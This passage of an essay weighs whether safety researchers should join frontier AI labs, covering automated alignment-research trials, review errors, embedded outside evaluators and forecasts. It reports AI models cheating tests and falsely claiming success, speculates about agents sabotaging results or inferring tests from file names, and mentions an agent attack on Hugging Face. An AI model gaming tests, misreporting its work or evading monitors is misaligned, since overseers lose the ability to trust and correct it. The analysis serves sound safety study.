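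They rejected both. On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a two and the other a one. Nearly all the co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to fail at the engineering, but the agents managed all of it, including hundreds of experiments and many repairs to faulty machines. Their early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the original authors', but they gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and then, with more than a hundred hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this inference "a huge leap".

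An automated reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round, often for the same faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a researcher might have started again. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for using the model unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The team discloses that several of its leading members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw most of the same failures. They plan further trials with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and those may go better.

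Opus 4.8 did the work in both the August study and the NeurIPS trial, so a weaker model can't explain the contrast. The most important difference between the tasks was probably that the August agents received a score showing whether each idea had worked. The agents in the NeurIPS trial had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about how much follows from this, because nobody knows to what extent progress at frontier labs depends on open-ended research. Alignment may depend on it more, if Carlsmith is right about the conceptual part.

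### Errors that survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about poor papers that experts accept than about those they reject, which do little damage. They assume for the sake of argument that the automated researchers aren't plotting against anyone. They are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways.

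In their model of the plan, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is safe to use. Nobody can safely measure this directly, so researchers have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to combine all the evidence, and they can get this badly wrong even if every paper is sound on its own.

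Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10 per cent, which is roughly 100 times what the team would estimate if it overlooked the shared theory.

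Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from automated ones. Training that rewards human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name. Copies of the same model share training and weights, so ten of them are likely to agree for bad reasons more often than ten people would. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment they might come to light only after a lab had deployed a dangerous system.

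So far this is mainly an argument about the future, though Bowkis and colleagues cite failures in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. They concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Chen and colleagues accept the argument and cite it as a reason to start with faults that objective tests can measure. But if a lab used agents only where such tests existed, its staff would still have to decide whether to trust the next model.

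### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

Even errors that a careful reader would spot may go unnoticed if nobody has time to read the work. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more agents could write than people could read. An agent might produce a thousand tokens (roughly a thousand words) a second, so ten thousand agents would produce about 10¹² a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for forty hours a week gets through 600,000 words in that week. A thousand such people would average about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents would write about ten thousand times as much as the people could read. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, that ratio would reach about a million to one by 2030.

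No research director reads everything her staff think or write. The August agents had to produce a short paper for every method, and people could read those papers and ignore the rest. Checking a random sample also works better than one would expect from Lermen's ratio. If 5 per cent of the results share a certain flaw, a person who examines a hundred at random has a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, however many thousands of results there are, but she still has to recognise it. And if an agent sabotaged only one result in ten thousand, the same sample would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

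Lermen expects labs to use other AI systems to summarise and monitor the work. He notes that this requires a monitor the lab already has reason to trust, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to provide. He also expects people to become complacent and check less after the first few rounds of output prove correct, as has happened with automated equipment in other industries.

### The labs' own measurements

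Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which Lermen notes its chief scientist had predicted for late 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

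Both companies measured themselves and have commercial reasons to report fast progress, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that succeeded, so it overstates how often the agents managed alone. If 70 per cent of tasks had succeeded and 55 per cent of those had needed help, the agents would have completed about 32 per cent of all tasks unaided. Neither figure shows how much of the work concerned alignment. Still, the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to be explained by rating errors alone, and it fits the engineering ability that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

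### The value of one more person

Someone deciding whether to join a lab would do well to ask which of her skills will still be scarce. Proposing and running experiments to improve a known score is probably a poor skill to rely on, because agents already do this for a few dollars an hour. A researcher who expects to spend the critical period tuning training methods will be competing with thousands of them.

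People seem likely to keep the job of choosing problems for longer. When someone notices a new way for models to go wrong and turns it into a test that is hard to cheat, every agent at the lab can start work on it, so a good test leads to more research as the number of agents grows. People may not keep this job forever, since Chen and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict rare or unknown faults. But the August agents depended on tests that people had picked.

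The ability to judge results is also scarce at present, and its value could rise and then fall. Suppose a lab has twenty reviewers who can each check ten results a month properly, while its researchers produce 150 a month. A twenty-first reviewer would add nothing. If agents increase the output to 2,000 a month, she can check ten results that the lab would otherwise have to ignore or accept unchecked. If the lab later acquires an automated reviewer that it has good reason to trust, she again adds almost nothing, except as a check on that reviewer. Greater AI labour could therefore make human understanding more valuable at first, as the multiplicative model predicts, and eventually make it obsolete.

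Human reviewers may be most valuable for only a short period. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI system could reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could train its agents on that system's verdicts and improve them quickly. In their trials, the automated reviewers rejected both papers, but both were bad, so the trials couldn't show whether the reviewers could recognize good research or would have rejected anything. If they could recognize it, the agents' lack of judgement may be temporary.

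The decision to trust a new model is probably the last task people would hand over to automated researchers, because a mistake there is the hardest to undo. A lab might want hundreds of reviewers but would probably want far fewer people making the final judgement, so most employees would contribute by supplying evidence and objections. Variety among reviewers matters more than their number. If human reviewers share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, another person with the same training and assumptions may repeat their mistakes, while someone who doubts the theory behind all ten papers could change the estimate from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

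A commenter on *a minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum link to Leike's post, thought that AI help was a major reason his own research might not matter in the long term. He considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly.

Someone who had prepared for that work might still find her skills unused while they were needed. Every human check takes time, and Carlsmith expects labs to weigh the extra safety from human supervision against the loss of competitiveness. A lab in a hurry might therefore hand the research to its agents before they had better judgement than its staff.

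## Whether the work has to be done inside the lab

If deciding whether to trust a new model is the last task that people hand over to AI, whoever does it will need access to the model, the evidence about it, and colleagues who will act on the answer. According to the third premise, only staff at the leading lab will have all of this in time.

A lab employee may have four advantages over an outside researcher. She may be able to work with a model before its release, run larger experiments, find out how the lab trained the model, and get a safety method into use. Some of these advantages are much easier to get from outside than others. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer a few outside evaluators part of what their own staff have.

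### The unreleased model

The best public evidence of how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its products comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had by then trained three models it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It finished training the first in July, and so had kept it internal for at least three months. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a three-month lead equals nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace.

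Someone without access to the model can't study it or use it as a research assistant. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The company's models were also improving only about twice as fast as a year before, so a twelvefold gain for individuals doesn't mean twelve times as much progress. But even a small part of that gain would leave outsiders well behind in a critical period of a few months.

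Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These trail the best closed models by an amount that depends on the test. Suppose they lag the best public model by six months, and the leading lab keeps its own model for three months before releasing it. An open model of the same ability would then appear nine months after the lab finished training. If the critical period began when training finished and lasted six months, the open model would arrive three months after it ended.

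Open models are good enough for much of the search for new methods, as the August 2026 experiments with automated researchers showed, but the final test has to run on the lab's own production systems. One of the best methods from the April experiments made no clear difference in that test. Outsiders could have done most of the work leading up to it, but they couldn't have run the test.

Labs have given outsiders access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning the models write before answering. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT Agent and the then-unreleased GPT-5 for OpenAI. Its staff received versions with some protections removed and met OpenAI's staff every week, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security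 Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

This access is earlier and closer than "outside testing" might suggest, but the British work was about biological misuse. A team can find ways past a model's safeguards in a few weeks. To learn whether a new training method makes the model more honest, the team would have to retrain the model and test it again, probably many times, and access for testing doesn't normally include retraining.

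### Computing power

Many alignment experiments are now cheap enough for a non-profit to run, including those the automated researchers ran in April and August. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Labs sometimes pay for the computing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which OpenAI is covering that cost for Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave.

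The gap is much larger for experiments that require training a frontier-size model or running many thousands of agents at once. In the scenario with ten worried employees at a careless company, Shlegeris imagined that they might have 3 per cent of the company's computing power, while one critic thought 0.3 per cent more likely. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, even the lower figure would give the ten employees $30 million worth a year, whereas METR's $71 million has to support a whole organisation.

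The employees would have to compete for that share with colleagues who have products to ship, and they might not get it. An outsider with a grant at least controls her own budget. The advantage also matters less to anyone who thinks alignment needs a new idea rather than larger experiments.

### How the lab trained it

Suppose a researcher finds that a model hides its mistakes. If its training rewarded hiding them, the remedy might be to change the reward. With only the finished model, she can describe the behaviour and guess at the cause. To test the guess, she needs the training data, the scoring rules and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

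METR has gained more access to internal company information over time. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR relied on an unredacted copy, a draft of the company's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later it spent about 11 weeks with internal data on the speed of Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the research was accelerating. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

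So people who were not employees examined the evidence, partly disagreed with the lab and said so publicly. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

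McCandlish's second reason is a good one, and it will probably become stronger as the critical period approaches. If a lab discovers how to make AI research much faster, publishing the explanation could help every competitor. A few outsiders may therefore learn what happened while the rest of the field has to rely on their account. For example, METR's access doesn't help a university researcher much if METR can't tell her what it saw.

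The lack of information also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the critical period has begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models ruled that out. Mowshowitz also noted that Greenblatt, who studies the question closely, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. A researcher who plans to join a lab only once the period starts could easily be several months late.

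### Evaluators with desks at the lab

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs let independent evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But in the negotiations that followed, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

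On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* compared their access to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators start with much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

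On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce and two other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with laptops, desks and internal systems | No access to model architecture or customer data |
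| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
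| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than an employee has. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

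The restriction on conversations may matter more than it seems, because an evaluator can request a document only if she knows or suspects it exists, and she often learns this from a casual remark. Anthropic has gone further by encouraging its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

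Time also limits what outsiders can do. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' reports as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An employee who had worked with the same systems for two years would have known better where to look.

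These arrangements are also voluntary, and most are short. Transluce's begins in early December and lasts six weeks, so it would miss a dangerous model that finished training in February. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment early in 2027. But a lab that believed it was in the last months of a race could decline to renew an agreement, and no lab has yet faced that choice.

Even so, embedded evaluators weaken the third premise. Someone who wants to be near the most capable models no longer has to join a lab's staff. She could work for METR, which accepts no payment from the labs for its evaluations. If she were embedded at Anthropic, she might see more than most employees do. There are few such positions, and the labs have a say in who fills them. But jobs on the labs' own safety teams are also scarce, and METR already has people or agreements at two of the leading companies.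 If labs adopt a rule now under discussion, an evaluator embedded at one lab couldn't work at another at the same time.

### Getting a method into use

An outside evaluator can tell a lab that its monitoring software misses certain attacks, but a staff member has to change the software. Of the four advantages, being able to make that change is the one outsiders are furthest from sharing.

Outside testers have some influence. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports,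 which led to changes in engineering, policy enforcement and model training.

A lab has strong reason to fix a flaw that would let criminals take over its customers' accounts. It has less reason to accept an outsider's advice that would delay a model by a month, and safety staff probably matter most in cases of this second kind. Transluce can press such advice because it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes directly to the committee. Goodfire comes closest to applying a method itself, because OpenAI wants it to help monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

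Shlegeris expects that during the dangerous period, many more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside a careless company than inside it. He therefore proposes a division of labour in which the outsiders do "exportable research", whose results the few insiders can apply. For example, an outside group might develop a program that watches AI agents for signs of sabotage, test it on public models, and publish the code with instructions. The insiders would connect it to the company's own agents and adjust it to the model that only the company can use.

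Suppose an inside team needs six months to develop a method of this sort and two to install it. In eight months the team can put one method into use, or four if outsiders supply methods that are already tested. If there is no inside team, none will be installed, however many the outsiders publish. But an eleventh or twelfth employee would spend most of her time developing methods that outsiders could have supplied.

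What people should work on depends on which companies are ahead. If one careless company has a clear lead, Shlegeris thinks more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt over reducing risks from their own systems. Their staff would then be outsiders to the leading company too. If several companies are level and some are careless, he thinks worried staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there. They don't need to use its models to do research for the whole field, because people at other companies have equally good models.

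Both cases are scenarios, but parts of the arrangement already exist. When Carlini explained his move, he noted that Anthropic has people whose job is to build good practice from the research community into the product. Policy ideas have also spread between labs. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the following year.

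Methods developed outside a lab may not work or be adopted inside it. Outsiders design them for systems they have never seen, and a commenter with experience at Google warned Shlegeris that he was underestimating how complicated the real systems are. Another commenter thought that a careless company might distrust research from elsewhere. Outsiders also need to know which problems insiders need solved, and a company may not let them find out. Carlini left Google DeepMind because getting his security papers approved had become considerably harder.

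In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who are afraid to speak will tell outsiders less.

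Exportable research supports a weaker version of the third premise: someone has to work inside the lab, but most contributors don't, and the value of one more insider depends on how many are already there. Shlegeris thinks an extra person adds much less to the adoption of safety methods at Anthropic, where many employees would try to implement them, than at a company with almost no such employees. He still considers Anthropic a possible place to do exportable research.

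### Employees without access

The argument for joining a lab depends on employees being able to use its best model. A lab that feared theft, leaks or misuse might restrict the model to the people who needed it. Suppose it gave access to 100 of its 2,000 technical staff, or 5 per cent. The people who test the model for danger might be among the first to get it, but a safety researcher who had spent two years on a different problem might have to study last year's model, with little more access than a customer.

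One commenter responding to Shlegeris described a more extreme scenario. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a company's leaders might need only a tiny group of trusted people. They could then build superintelligence without telling the rest of the staff, either because they feared leaks or because they wanted power for themselves. The ten worried employees would still have jobs at the company but would be excluded from its important work.

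There is little public evidence that labs already keep safety staff away from their best models. The same commenter had heard that companies restrict the flow of information between teams to some extent, but this is hearsay. Another replied that any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people has poor information flow unless it works hard to prevent this. An employee who has to ask five teams to find out which agents are running, and with what permissions, is in a weak position even if nobody is hiding anything from her.

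Security rules have become stricter for outsiders, and labs have reason to apply similar rules to staff. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR's team, though it shares nearly everything else. One proposal in the October negotiations would have had lab employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked. A company that takes such precautions with six people from a friendly non-profit may also come to worry about its several thousand employees, any of whom could leave for a competitor.

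The terms of a job matter more than the name of the employer. Carlini spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from founders to junior researchers, before he accepted. He received assurances about the safety work he could do there, but admitted that he had been given some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same. Someone who wants to be useful in the critical period would need to ask more than he did, including whether her team will have access to the most capable model while it is still secret, and who could revoke that access.

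## Being at the right lab at the right time

Carlini could question Anthropic about his access because he already knew which company he wanted to join. Someone who takes a job for the sake of the critical period also has to guess which company will have the most capable systems then. The fourth premise holds only if she guesses correctly and still works there when the period comes.

### Which lab leads

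Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model and records which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Of these, the median model led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

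The lead changed companies less often than this suggests, because a company's new model often replaced its own earlier one at the top. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro was overtaken by GPT-5, and GPT-5 by GPT-5 Pro. Based on the developers and release dates in Epoch's data, the lead passed from one company to another about eight times in those 28 months, and OpenAI held it about 80% of the time. A researcher who tried to follow the lead would have had to change jobs every three or four months, but one who joined OpenAI in early 2024 and stayed would usually have been at the company with the top public model.

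Some of the changes were also too small to mean much. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if its score is at all higher, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it revises old scores as it adds tests. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, according to the news site ProPakistani, but Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The top score is also an uncertain guide to usefulness. Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, in early December 2026, but wrote that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5 because the new model had got worse in many practical ways.

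The company with the best public model may not have the best model. Suppose lab A finishes a strong model in January and releases it in February, while lab B finishes a stronger one in January but doesn't release it until June. For four months, A would appear to be ahead even though B was. This could realistically happen, since Anthropic had kept three finished models internal by November 2026. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it couldn't establish whether OpenAI or Google had a better model.

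A small lead could also become a large one at the wrong moment. Todd made this point on The Cognitive Revolution when discussing how AI might concentrate power. If two companies follow the same exponential path two months apart, the leader stays ahead by the same factor, but that factor increases if growth becomes faster than exponential. For example, a two-month lead is a factor of about 1.26 when ability (on some suitable scale) doubles every six months, and a factor of four when it doubles every month. The lab that matters most in the critical period may therefore be the one that happened to be a few weeks ahead when the period began, and nobody can reliably predict that years in advance.

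### Moving to another lab

A researcher who guessed wrong could change employers, and some people do this very quickly. On a Monday in January 2026, Barret Zoph told Mira Murati, who runs the start-up Thinking Machines, that he was considering leaving. She dismissed him that Wednesday, and OpenAI announced that it had hired him, according to a company memo quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been preparing the hire for several weeks. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic two days later. That summer Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly returned to OpenAI within days of announcing her departure, to work on recursive self-improvement (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

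A company will reorganize to hire people this famous, but less prominent staff also commonly move between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the firm Zeki on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the preceding year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

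Contracts can slow a move to another lab. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they draw a salary but can't join a rival. A six-month critical period could begin and end in that time. California doesn't enforce most such clauses, so they matter more for staff in places like London, where a notice period may add another one to three months. Companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares that become theirs in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest.

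After that, she has to learn a new company's systems and find out who makes the decisions. If hiring takes two months, her notice period three, and learning the job another three, she becomes useful eight months after deciding to move. In the period Epoch studied, the leading company changed about twice every eight months. It therefore makes more sense to choose a company likely to remain among the leaders than whichever one is currently in front.

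### Spreading staff across labs or gathering them in one

Each person has to pick one lab, but the people who worry about catastrophe could spread out across several. Todd said that ideally every leading company would have some of them, though he doubted that enough people could manage this.

The case for spreading out across labs depends on how the benefit grows with the number of people at the right one. Suppose there are forty such people and four labs, each equally likely to be the one that matters. If they spread out evenly, ten will certainly be at the right lab. If they all join one lab, there is a 25 per cent chance that all forty will be at the right one. The expected number is ten either way, so if each person adds the same amount, the expected benefit is the same.

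If the first few people at a lab take the easiest opportunities, spreading people across labs is better. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the number of people at a lab, so that four times as many do twice as much good. Spreading them out gives √10, or about 3.2 units, while gathering them at one lab gives an average of ¼ × √40, or about 1.6. But if a lab needs at least twenty such people before they have any effect, perhaps because fewer can't staff a full safety team or win an argument with management, spreading them achieves nothing and gathering them has a one in four chance of working.

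Knowing something about which lab will lead changes the best split. Under the square-root assumption, each lab's best share is proportional to the square of its chance of mattering. If one lab has a 40 per cent chance and the other three have 20 per cent each, about 23 of the forty should go to the favourite and about six to each of the others. So even a moderate favourite should get more than half, but every lab should get some.

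In practice people choose for themselves, and many seem to be choosing Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found engineers eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely in the case of DeepMind. Those figures cover engineers regardless of their views on risk, but safety staff have an additional reason to make the same move. According to Todd, people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. As evidence, he said that pretty much everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had quit.

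This makes spreading worried employees across labs harder than it looks from the arithmetic. An additional worried employee would probably add most at a lab that has few of them, but she is also likely to leave that lab soonest. If such employees stay at a careless lab for an average of two years, keeping ten of them there requires about five new recruits a year. Todd thinks most people should work somewhere whose mission they share and leave the careless companies to the unusual few who can tolerate them.

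### When the period might come

Forecasters disagree about the date by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave odds in May 2026, and OpenAI has set itself a target. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from the public.

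| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
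| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests, including conversation and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
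| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The definitions explain some of the spread. Doing AI research is easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, and Metaculus' harder question requires a robot. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the institute's experts put a similar achievement around 2050.

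The institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR's November report on Anthropic considerably changed the AI Futures forecasts. METR guessed that AI had caused around 80 per cent of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. Under their most aggressive model, based on the views of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4 per cent.

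They then extended several trends to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. When they adjusted their main model to fit METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods agree partly because most of them rely on measurements from one company, Anthropic. If its progress since October 2025 was a temporary burst, most of the dates would be too early.

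The group's revisions to its own forecasts are another reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Three months later, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone who had planned a career around the August forecast would have had to change plans in November.

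Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters are relying on the wrong evidence. He compared the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's benchmark trend would predict. He suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. His criticism does not directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because he had little Anthropic data and he and METR measured different things. But it makes it less likely that one company's benchmark scores translate smoothly into an AI that can do the whole job.

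Mowshowitz took a position between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He concluded that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than this or fails if the crucial events come later.

Most of these milestones fall near the end of the period when human researchers are useful. Once a company prefers AI researchers to the world's best human researchers, it has less reason to hire another person. Someone who believes the 2027 forecast should therefore expect most of her opportunity to come before then, so she has months at most to get hired.

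### Whether it has already begun

The critical period, in the broad sense, has probably started, since models already help with research and can break into other companies, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, Cotra, who had read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy, said she thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

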